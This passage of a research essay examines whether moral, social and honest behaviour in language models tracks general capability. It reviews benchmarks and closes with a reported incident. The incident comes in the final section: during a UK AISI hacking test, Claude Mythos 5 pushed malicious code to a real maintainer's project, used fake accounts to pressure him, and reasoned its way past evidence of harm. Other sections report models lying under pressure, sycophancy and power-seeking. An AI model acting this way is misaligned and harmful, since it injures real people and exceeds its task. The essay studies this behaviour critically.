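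A 2026 extension of Epoch's index has four axes instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks as an agent, and older question-answering tests. One reason is that no single scale can fit the results of both humans and models. Ordinary people find the abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate science, while many models show the opposite pattern. But only 6 percent of the table of scores was filled in, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes until its designers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. With so much data missing, the number and meaning of the axes depend partly on those assumptions.

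### The missing moral tests

None of these analyses includes a separate score for moral judgement. Epoch sorts its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and none of those it names in its component analysis is a moral test. Krakauer's core battery covers general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues cite for their factor analysis cover expert knowledge, coding, following instructions, work as an agent and reading long documents. Kearns states that BIG-Bench Hard does not assess safety or alignment, though its sarcasm task requires a little social reasoning. Some batteries use MMLU, which has a moral section, but they use only its total score or other parts.

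In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the tests closest to moral ones cover social bias and recognising toxic comments. Both load heavily on the reasoning factor, at 1.01 and 0.83, alongside mathematics. This is weak evidence that decency and mathematics go together, because the factor is dominated by two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, and because recognising that a comment is abusive shows moral knowledge at most.

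Ilić and Gignac's "Ethics" score combines the MMLU questions on international law, business ethics and philosophy. These are exam questions that a student could answer from a textbook without being able to help anyone make a decision. The score correlates at 0.98 with a score for health knowledge, at 0.99 with one that mixes marketing, computer security, global facts and miscellaneous questions, and at 0.84 with one that combines algebra and statistics.

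Correlations that high are a reason to doubt that the "Ethics" score measures anything specific to ethics. Kearns describes two standard requirements for a test of any ability. It should agree with other tests of the same ability, and it should agree less well with tests of different ones. The "Ethics" score fails the second requirement because it ranks models almost exactly as a quiz on marketing and computer security does. It shows that models with more textbook knowledge of ethics also have more textbook knowledge of other subjects, as one would expect of models trained on the same textbooks.

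A large general factor would not settle whether moral competence is separable from general ability, even if the battery included a good moral test. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.7, the first component explains 73 percent of the variance. Adding an eleventh test that measures moral judgement and correlates with none of the others lowers that share to 66 percent. This would still pass as strong evidence of general ability, even though moral judgement is statistically separable from everything else in the battery. The moral test's own loading on the first component, which would be zero, shows the separation.

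This can happen with real tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles that psychologists use to measure abstract reasoning. Puzzle scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher, but the 75 percent factor gave no reason to expect that a reasoning test might correlate so weakly with the other benchmarks.

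As the ADeLe Team points out, factor analysis works on differences between models, so it will also miss an ability, even an important one, that nearly all the models in a sample share or nearly all lack. The team uses this to explain, in part, why studies of different generations of models disagree about the number of factors. If every leading developer trains its models to give kind, sensible answers to ordinary personal problems, the models will score almost the same on a test of those answers. The test will then have a low correlation with every other test, even if the answers depend completely on general ability. So a low loading for moral judgement would be weak evidence of separability unless the models clearly differed in how good their judgement was.

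### Why scores rise together

Comparing models from different years can make abilities look connected when they may not be. Models from 2025 do much better than models from 2019 on nearly everything, so scores on any two tests that both take will correlate. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for caution about its own correlations, which are higher for benchmarks that cover many years of releases. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in each test. Two tests with nothing in common except that trend would correlate at between 0.47 and 0.72, which is enough to produce a fairly strong general factor.

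Time explains only part of the correlation between tests. Krakauer also fitted a straight line to each test's improvement over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below the line. On his five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, and all the correlations stayed positive. Models that are better at mathematics than their release date would predict also tend to be better at programming. Some of this must come from money and size, since companies release small, cheap models and large, expensive ones in the same month.

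The models also learn from much the same text. If one company's collection of training text is larger and cleaner than another's, its model will probably know more about both acids and what people say at funerals, even if neither kind of knowledge helps with the other. A correlation of this sort would disappear if somebody changed the collection selectively, for instance by removing text about acids and keeping text about funerals.

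Developers also know which tests their customers and rivals watch, and they work on all of them. They are reluctant to announce a model that is better than its predecessor at coding but worse at science. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal testing. A model that is good with people but very bad at chemistry might therefore never be released or appear in the benchmark data. The samples contain no model like the companion, and their correlations describe the models developers have chosen to build.

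Epoch's post describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. The post treats the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. It proposes testing this by finding a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

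Even the deep world would be less discouraging for the companion than it sounds, because a general ability to reason does not supply facts. A companion that reasons well could still be ignorant of chemistry if its training text left the subject out. But it might learn chemistry quickly from a textbook that a user pasted into the conversation, which would matter to anyone relying on its ignorance for safety.

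### A general factor without a general ability

Psychologists have argued for a century over whether the general factor in human test scores corresponds to anything in the mind. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that a single capacity causes it. He lists several theories that accept the regularity but reject that claim.

The oldest is Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916. Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small, independent abilities, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose there are 100 such abilities, all equally important, and each test uses 70 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 49, and their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. The first component of three such tests accounts for 80 percent of the variance, as in the earlier example, even though this example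 includes no general ability.

A language model could easily work like this. A chemistry question and a question about a quarrel both require it to parse long sentences, handle negation, keep track of who or what did something, and ignore irrelevant details, but only the chemistry question requires it to know about acids. Scores on the two kinds of question would then correlate strongly across models, as they would if one large mechanism handled most of the processing for both. Distinguishing between these two arrangements requires experiments on the networks themselves.

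*Mutualism*, a more recent theory, holds that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child who reads well picks up more words, and a child who knows more words finds reading easier. After some years the two abilities correlate, even though no third ability causes both. Something similar may happen in pretraining, where what a network has already learned affects how easily it learns the next thing. Learning to follow cause and effect in science texts might help a network predict the effects of an unkind remark, and learning from stories about people might help it follow an argument in a science text. This is one way technical knowledge could matter while moral judgement is forming but not afterwards.

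## How scores on moral and social tests track general capability

The factor analyses had no separate moral score, but researchers can also compare models' results on a moral test with a measure of their general capability. Ren and colleagues did this because they suspected that developers were presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They took 26 chat models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Falcon model with 180 billion, and combined their results on 12 benchmarks into one capability score, the first principal component, which explained 71 percent of the variance. The benchmarks covered common sense, reading, logic, medicine, science and mathematics. For each safety test, they calculated the *capabilities correlation*, the rank correlation between the test and the capability score. They reversed some scores so that a higher one always meant a safer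 model.

Three of the tests concerned ethics. ETHICS describes everyday situations and measures whether a model recognises what people ordinarily count as right or wrong. Its correlation with capability was 0.82, close to MMLU's 0.83, even though MMLU's figure was raised by its being one of the 12 tests in the capability score. MACHIAVELLI has the model choose a character's actions in text adventure games and measures how much it seeks power and causes harm. The correlation was −0.50, so more capable models tended to behave worse. The third test measured sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user seems to prefer. Resistance to sycophancy had a correlation of −0.67 with capability.

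Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures ethical knowledge, which grows with capability, while the other two tests measure *propensities*, or what a model tends to do. They offer this distinction cautiously and advise against relying on it without measuring each new test, since their main complaint about safety research is that plausible distinctions often turn out to be wrong. The distinction rests on only one test of knowledge and two of propensity. The MACHIAVELLI correlation of −0.50 is also less dramatic than it sounds, because models' scores differed little and a rank correlation doesn't reflect the size of differences. With 26 models, its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.74 to −0.14. More skilful models may also gather more power simply because they are better at the game.

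The study covers many other safety tests, and about half of them mostly track capability.

| What a high score means | Test | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids harm and power-seeking in games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Does not echo the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Gives answers that people or model judges prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, AlpacaEval | 0.79, 0.62, 0.60 |
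| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Avoids social bias | Winogender, Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs | 0.76, 0.33, 0.29 |
| Avoids social bias when the text settles the answer, and when it does not | BBQ | 0.77, −0.37 |
| Answers hard science questions, or questions on long passages | GPQA, QuALITY | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Follows simple instructions, or rules under attack | IFEval, RuLES Red Team | 0.58, 0.16 |
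| Copes with misleading or altered text | ANLI, AdvGLUE | 0.82, 0.66 |
| Refuses harmful requests disguised by attackers | Three jailbreak tests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | WMDP | −0.88, −0.81, −0.86 |

The last row matters for the companion. Because the scoring is reversed, −0.81 means that more capable models did much better on questions about chemistry that would help someone make a weapon. The study does not give the correlation between performance on those questions and ETHICS scores, but the published figures imply that it is at least 0.33. It would be about 0.67 (0.82 × 0.81) if general capability were all that connected them. So among these 26 models, those with higher ETHICS scores generally did better on the chemical weapons questions too. As in the factor analyses, though, none of the models resembled the companion.

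The way a test is scored can create or remove a correlation. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways on MMLU. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, because its formula rewards correct answers as well as realistic confidence. A measure that counts only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.20. The test format may similarly have created the correlation for ETHICS, which requires a model to read a short text and match a fixed answer, as most of the capability tests do.

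### A moral benchmark with no fixed answers

Moral reasoning looked almost unrelated to capability in *MOREBENCH* (2025). In 59 percent of the benchmark's 1,000 dilemmas, a person wants advice, and in the rest an AI system has to decide for itself. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about these cases should include or avoid. The published results cover 14 reasoning models on 500 of the dilemmas. Another language model checked the responses against every criterion, and it agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did.

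Each criterion has a weight between −3 and 3, never zero. Suppose the case is the daughter who wonders whether to stop her father from driving. An expert might give 3 points for noticing the danger to other people, 2 for suggesting a medical assessment, 2 for considering what the father would lose, and −3 for advising her to hide the keys and lie about it. A response handles a criterion correctly if it meets a positive one or avoids a negative one. Its score is

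100 × (total size of the weights handled correctly) / (total size of all the weights)

where the size of a weight ignores its minus sign. A response that mentions the danger and the assessment, forgets the father's loss and does not recommend lying would score 100 × (3 + 2 + 3)/10, or 80. (The published formula counts a failure as −1, which would put the lowest possible score at −100, but the published scores fit the version given here.)

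Longer responses have more chances to meet criteria, so the benchmark also has a length-corrected score, which multiplies the original by 1,000 and divides by the average response length in characters. A model that scores 75 with responses averaging 5,000 characters drops to 15 after correction, and one that scores 40 with responses averaging 1,000 characters stays at 40.

The paper compares both scores with four other measures: Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer; Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields; a mathematics competition; and a programming benchmark. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. The largest model did not have the highest uncorrected score in any of the five model families with more than one size. *MOREBENCH* suggests that large models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, while small ones have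 to write out each step and so meet more criteria.

These results come from *thinking traces*, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. For many of the commercial models, outsiders can see only a summary of the trace. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36 on its traces and 74 on its final answers, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 73 on final answers. Across the 14 models, uncorrected trace scores correlated with final-answer scores at only 0.21. A person asking for advice gets the final answer, so trace scores are a poor guide to the advice's quality.

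The appendix gives separate results for final answers, which correlate somewhat more positively with capability, at between −0.115 and 0.429. It repeats the claim that smaller models tend to do best, but its table shows a weaker pattern. The largest model came first in two of the five families, Claude and Qwen, and trailed the best by at most 2.4 points in the other three.

Dividing scores by length makes the corrected scores depend more on length than on content. Uncorrected scores for final answers ranged from 63 to 78, while average lengths ranged from about 2,100 to 6,400 characters. Ranking the 14 models by corrected score gives almost the same order as ranking them from shortest to longest, with only three pairs of neighbours swapped. Half of the correlations for final answers use the corrected score, so they mostly measure how capability relates to brevity. The uncorrected score has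 the opposite weakness of favouring long answers, and the two Claude models, which wrote by far the shortest answers, came last on it.

The benchmark also seems to reward coverage more than judgement. As a check, experts wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. Reassuringly, the criteria distinguished deliberately poor essays from good ones, and good essays that argued for opposite conclusions scored about the same. But the good essays scored only 53 to 55, while the models' final answers averaged 72. The models probably scored higher because they mentioned more things, rather than because they reasoned so much better than specialists who were trying to write well.

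### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies compared very different sets of models, which could explain why one correlation was 0.82 and the other near zero. Ren and colleagues included models that could barely hold a conversation. All 14 models in *MOREBENCH* were reasoning models from 2025, so they probably differed much less in capability. A narrower spread lowers a correlation even when the underlying relation stays the same, an effect called *range restriction*. For example, height predicts success at basketball very well in the general population but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

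The size of the effect is easy to work out if a model's moral score is a straight-line function of its capability plus unrelated influences. With a correlation of r, capability accounts for r² of the variance in moral scores and everything else for 1 − r². Now choose models whose spread in capability is only u times as wide as before. The first part shrinks to r²u² and the second stays the same, so the new correlation is

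ru / √(r²u² + 1 − r²)

If r is 0.82 and the spread is a quarter as wide, the formula gives 0.205/√(0.042 + 0.328), or about 0.34. The figure of a quarter is only an illustration, because nobody has placed both sets of models on one scale. But dropping the 12 weakest of Ren and colleagues' 26 models cuts the spread of capability scores to just under half, and the formula then gives about 0.57.

With only 14 models, the correlations are uncertain. A measured correlation of 0.2 has a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.7, which contains 0.34, 0.57 and zero. The lowest published correlation, −0.245, has an interval that ends at 0.33, just below 0.34, but this is weak evidence of a conflict because that correlation was the lowest of eight. So *MOREBENCH* neither establishes that moral reasoning is statistically separable from capability nor confirms the link in the ETHICS results.

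Some difference probably remains, because the two benchmarks measure different things. A model does well on ETHICS by recognising the accepted verdict, and on the expert criteria by writing down many relevant considerations without being told which ones. Once a model knows most of those considerations, its score depends largely on its thoroughness, which comes partly from post-training. Zhu and Lazar's results fit this explanation, since their small models could list nearly as many of the philosophers' points as frontier models but used fewer when analysing a case.

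The scores for individual models are more useful to a builder than the correlations. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 75 on its final answers, slightly higher than GPT-5. So the companion may not need a frontier model's ability to write a thorough analysis of a family dilemma, though the Qwen model is also a general reasoning model.

### Crash dilemmas across a wide range of sizes

If range restriction explains part of the difference, a study with a wide range of models should find a stronger relation, and one did. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations, with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, on dilemmas from the Moral Machine. This online experiment had collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas vary nine factors,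 including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they are crossing legally.

For each of nine factors, Takemoto estimated how much changing it alone, for example from an old person to a young one, altered the chance that the model would spare that side. The distance D between a model's nine estimates and those for people shrank as the model's number of parameters S grew, roughly as D ∝ S^−0.10. The rank correlation between size and distance was −0.73, and size accounted for half the variance in distance on a logarithmic scale. The relation held after Takemoto allowed for differences between model families. Release date had no additional effect, but 95 percent of the models came from 2024 and 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear.

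With an exponent of −0.10, a model ten times as large is only about 21 percent closer to human preferences, and halving the distance requires a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering were closer to human preferences than others of the same size, and this advantage was greatest for small models. Developers of small models might therefore get some of the benefit of size through reasoning training.

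Takemoto's study uses model size as a rough stand-in for capability, with published estimates for the many commercial models whose developers do not disclose it. The study measures one form of moral performance, agreement with average human choices. If people on average favour a high-status pedestrian over a homeless one, a model scores better by doing the same. A model that answered at random would show no effect for any of the nine factors, and its distance from people would equal the overall strength of human preferences. Some of the improvement with size may therefore come from larger models answering more consistently, without any change in what they value.

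### Social tests

Tests of social reasoning are closer to the companion's work than dilemmas about whom a car should hit, because it will spend more time working out what people feel. The results of social tests conflict even more sharply. Paech (2023), in *EQ-Bench*, reported a correlation of 0.97 between scores on that test and MMLU, higher than any figure in the table of safety tests above. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, concluded that social intelligence in models is distinct from academic intelligence.

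Paech's test has 60 questions, each based on a short, tense dialogue written by GPT-4. In one, an artist accuses a critic of dissecting art like a corpse on an autopsy table, and the model being tested rates from 0 to 10 how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive the critic will feel. The scoring program rescales the four ratings to add up to 10 and compares them with reference ratings that Paech chose. A question's score is 10 minus the sum of the differences, and random answers score about zero.

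The correlation with MMLU comes from 16 models whose MMLU scores ranged from 27, which is close to guessing, to 86. Among the eight models that scored between 59 and 71, the correlation between the two tests falls to about 0.69, while the formula for range restriction gives 0.76. A reader who saw only these eight might well conclude that emotional understanding and academic knowledge are related but clearly different.

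The high correlation was also partly a design goal. Paech lists agreement with broad benchmarks as a desirable property of a test and proposes emotional understanding as a quick proxy for general intelligence. Ren and colleagues would count the same correlation against a safety test. EQ-Bench adapted its question format from SECEU, an earlier test of emotional understanding that correlates only weakly with EQ-Bench and the broad benchmarks. SECEU used a group of people's average ratings as its reference answers, offered only plausible emotions, and required a model's ratings to add up to 10. Paech argues that these choices made SECEU a worse test. That may be right, since a weak early model scored almost as high as GPT-3.5 on it. But anyone who chooses a test of social understanding because it tracks general capability can't then use that test as independent evidence that the two go together.

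Xu and colleagues built their test, SESI, from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for relationship advice. It has about 500 multiple-choice questions, 100 for each of five abilities, such as inferring what someone feels or influencing how a situation turns out. GPT-3.5 wrote the correct answers by summarising the five most popular replies to each post. Among the 13 models tested, GPT-3.5 came first with 55 percent, just ahead of GPT-4 with 54 percent, although GPT-4 was far better at mathematics and most other academic tests. GPT-3.5 may have had an advantage because it wrote the correct answers.

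The paper's title is accurate, but its data do not show that the two kinds of intelligence are unrelated. Among the 12 models with a full set of scores, the social test correlates with MMLU at about 0.53 and with the other academic tests at between 0.43 and 0.76, highest for reading comprehension. The academic tests mostly correlate more strongly with one another. With only 12 models, though, the confidence interval around 0.53 runs from just below zero to about 0.85. The academic scores are also uncertain. Xu and colleagues measured Llama 2 70B at 42.5 on MMLU, while Paech lists the same chat model at 63. Both may be correct for the format used, since Xu and colleagues had the models write free replies and then extracted an answer from each.

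The errors in SESI suggest one reason why capability and social skill might diverge. The most common error was what Xu and colleagues call superficial friendliness. When another person had harmed the user, for example, models kept recommending tolerance, however serious the harm. Telling a model to be less agreeable usually improved its score. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback had taught the models a fixed friendly manner. If so, some models knew enough to give better advice but had learned a habit that stopped them, and more knowledge would not have fixed it. This habit would be especially bad in an AI companion, because someone in an abusive relationship may need to hear that patience is a mistake.

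More recent models still show both patterns. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models play characters in 5,702 social scenes. In one scene, two former colleagues meet for coffee; one has a successful start-up and the other fears losing his job. Each model wrote what it thought the characters felt and wanted, then what its own character would say or do. At least three trained annotators judged each comparison between two models, and their judgements produced a ranking like the one used for chess players. GPT-5.1 came first, narrowly ahead of models from Alibaba and ByteDance.

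Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving. Their main evidence is two pairs of models that scored similarly on science, coding and agent benchmarks but ranked very differently on social ability. In one pair, GLM-5 ranked well below Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such pairs are common even when two abilities are strongly correlated. If social and general scores correlated at 0.8, two models with identical general scores would still typically differ by about 0.85 standard deviations on the social test. The pairs therefore rule out a near-perfect correlation like Paech's 0.97, but not a strong one. The rest of the ranking fits a positive correlation, since the three lowest-ranked models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-oss-20B and an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters, were all small.

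GPT-oss-20B was also among the 14 models in *MOREBENCH*, where it beat the larger GPT-oss-120B on both its traces and its final answers. A small model can apparently list the considerations in a dilemma quite well and still do badly when people judge what it thinks and says in a scene. The two studies used different cases and compared the model with different ones, so the link between their results is loose, but it is a reason not to choose a base model for the companion from written moral analysis alone.

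Automated scoring would be unreliable for the social scenes. When Wang and colleagues had four language models judge them, the models agreed with human experts 43 to 45 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for another human annotator. An automated judge could check whether an essay mentions a given consideration about as well as people could, perhaps because that task is much easier.

The models' ranking on social ability also depended on the kind of scene. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking within one kind, such as family or romance, was fairly stable when they split the data in half, but it often changed a good deal between kinds. A model that handled strangers well was not reliably good with friends or with a boss. An overall social score, and its correlation with MMLU or any other measure, therefore depends on the mix of scenes in the test. For the companion, a builder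 would do better to rank models on family quarrels, illness and trouble at work, because those are the situations its users will bring.

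## Whether more capable models behave better

A model may know what people consider wrong and still do it when it has a task to finish. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models tended to do worse on tests of power-seeking and sycophancy. Later studies have looked at conduct more directly, starting with lying.

### Honesty and accuracy

Honesty is convenient to study because researchers can compare a model's statements with its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone else accept it. A model that sincerely gives the wrong date is inaccurate but honest. Earlier tests of "truthfulness" mostly measured accuracy, so models seemed to become more honest as they learned more facts.

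Each of the benchmark's 1,500 items concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The researchers ask about it neutrally three times to establish what the model believes. Separately, they give the model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking for a press statement that the truth would undermine. The accuracy score measures whether the model's belief matches the facts, and the honesty score measures whether its statement matches its belief.

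Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The second figure probably exaggerates the decline in honesty, because the honesty score is the share of items on which a model did not lie, including those where it dodged the question or had no consistent belief. A small model that doesn't know the poverty rate can't lie about it, so ignorance improves its score. More capable models may also be better at writing the press statement they were asked for. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, a post that introduces the test, reports that other versions of the score gave slightly weaker but still negative correlations. It is therefore unclear how much honesty falls with scale, but it did not appear to rise in these models.

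Developers' choices seem to matter more than capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 27 percent of the items and Grok 2 on 63 percent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises later experiments of the same type, in which models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty, and stronger reasoning did not ensure it. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B scored far above every other model tested.

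Researchers can make a model more honest by adjusting its internal activity while it writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways of doing this with Llama 3.3 70B. The best method raised the model's share of honest answers on MASK from 54 to 81 percent, with smaller gains on made-up statistics than on known facts. The adjustment adds no knowledge, so ignorance cannot have been the main cause of the original lies.

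An honest model may still be good at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' scores on MASK, an honesty benchmark, with how often they won a game in which one player must hide that they are an imposter. The correlation was −0.16, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.45.

### Cooperation in economic games

In some experiments, reasoning models were much less generous than other models, even though they should be better at working out the consequences of their actions. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested pairs of models from four developers in standard economic games, with 100 trials of each. Only one model in each pair reasoned at length before answering.

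In the *public goods game*, four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them in a common pot. The pot doubles, and everyone gets an equal share. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, so keeping the points leaves them with more whatever the others do. But each player ends up with 200 points if all four contribute, compared with 100 if nobody does. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each decide whether to give 100 points to the other, who receives 200. In the *dictator game*, one player decides how many of 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

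| Model without reasoning / with reasoning | Points given in the dictator game | Gives in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributes in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50 / 42 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47 / 30 | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 49 / 28 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41 / 32 | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

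The reasoning version cooperated less in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Most of the pairs are separately released models, which may differ in other ways. The Claude pair is one model with its thinking switched off and on, and its cooperation in the last two games hardly changed. GPT-4o was also compared with itself, and the effect was much larger. When Li and Shirado made it work through 15 steps before deciding, its contributions to the common pot fell from 96 to 33 percent. In one of the shorter trials, the last step GPT-4o wrote for itself was to "ensure self-interest", although nobody had told it to maximise its own points. So reasoning at length does not always make a model selfish, but it may when the model takes winning points to be the aim.

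Li and Shirado also tested whether models would pay to punish a player who had taken points from another player. GPT-4o did so in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. The DeepSeek and Claude models showed no consistent pattern across the punishment games.

In another experiment, groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Groups made up only of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups made up only of o1. In groups with two of each, o1 contributed less than GPT-4o and shared in the returns from GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less, o1 contributed somewhat more, and cooperation settled below 50 percent. Each o1 player earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups earned less the more o1 players they had.

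### Greed or a better grasp of the game

Newer reasoning models look less selfish. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Generous partners rewarded cooperation and often forgave betrayal, while extortionate partners cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. Their overall cooperation rates were 52 to 57 percent, compared with 43 to 57 percent for three older models without extended reasoning.

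The same researchers added a *harmony game*, in which cooperating is the best choice for each player whatever the other does. The newer models cooperated every time. The older ones, including GPT-4o, cooperated about 60 percent of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner's last move. Refusing to cooperate in this game hurts both players, so a player who refuses has misunderstood it. This makes GPT-4o's generosity in Li and Shirado's games less impressive, because it may have come from a habit of choosing the nice-sounding option.

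Better strategic understanding cannot explain every fall in cooperation, however. The dictator game involves no strategy, because the partner cannot respond, yet all four reasoning models gave away less. They apparently put more weight on their own points. Whether that is a moral failing depends on facts the games leave out. The points are worth nothing to a model, and if it were playing for a client, keeping them might be its job. A test of moral competence would change something morally relevant, such as how badly the partner needs the points, and check whether the model gives more.

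The last round of the long game gives clearer evidence that models with similar understanding can behave differently. In that round, a player can betray a generous partner without risking retaliation. GPT-5.2 always did, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expressions. All three had played the harmony game perfectly, so they probably understood the payoffs about equally well. De Melo and colleagues caution that the older and newer models also differ in size, training text and safety training, so extended reasoning may not be why the newer ones did better at the games.

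For the companion, the relevant cases are arrangements such as three siblings sharing the care of their mother. Each sibling has an easier week if the other two drive her to hospital. If an assistant advised all three to act as o1 played, no one would drive her.

### High-minded reasons and ordinary choices

Economic games record models' choices but not their reasons. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared choices with reasons in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug he can't afford in order to save his dying wife. Three language models then scored more than 600 responses on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through respect for rules and social order (stage 4) to universal ethical principles (stage 6).

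About half of human adults reason at stage 4, and roughly a fifth at stages 5 and 6. For the models, the share at stages 5 and 6 was 86 percent. Even an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model averaged 5.17, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest average, 6.00. Larger models tended to score higher, but size explained only 27 percent of the variance, and all the averages were within one stage of each other. With 13 models, the 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.52 between size and score is also wide, running from about zero to 0.83.

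Some models gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of stage 3 or 4, a mismatch they call *moral decoupling*. It was strongest in three medium-sized models, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in two of the largest reasoning models. So in this study the most capable models were somewhat better at matching reasons to choices. GPT-oss-120B was among the worst despite having done very well on MASK, which is a reason not to treat good conduct as a single trait.

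The researchers conclude that models have probably learned to sound morally mature without the development that produces maturity in people. Kohlberg's scale is a doubtful way to establish this. Psychologists dispute the scale, and its top stages closely resemble the language of rights and dignity that developers reward in training. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. The scoring models were trained in the same way and may favour the same language. The comparison with people is also odd, because a language model learns from text written mostly by adults. There is no reason a good one should pass through childish stages first, or end up with the average adult's score.

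A further problem with the decoupling result is that Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person can use reasons from any stage to defend either stealing the drug or not stealing it. To call a choice "stage 3", a researcher has to assume which choice a more principled person would make. A model's choice in a written dilemma is also only text, so it is closer to a moral judgment than to moral conduct.

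### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 a very capable model did something harmful that it could recognise as harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

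During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe this, the attack would have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the run from just before the malicious submission, with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

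With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued attacking in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. The model therefore usually stopped when told not to attack, but did not stop when given only evidence that a real person would be harmed. Moral competence would require it to stop because of that evidence alone.

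The model may have failed to apply during the task what it could say when questioned. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people in 11 to 57 percent of the runs where models attacked, depending on the model.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. For example, it reasoned that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. It also took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model that year. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported a conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 produced more such arguments than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, and therefore also rewarded reasoning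 that made finishing seem acceptable, but they could not check this without access to the training process.

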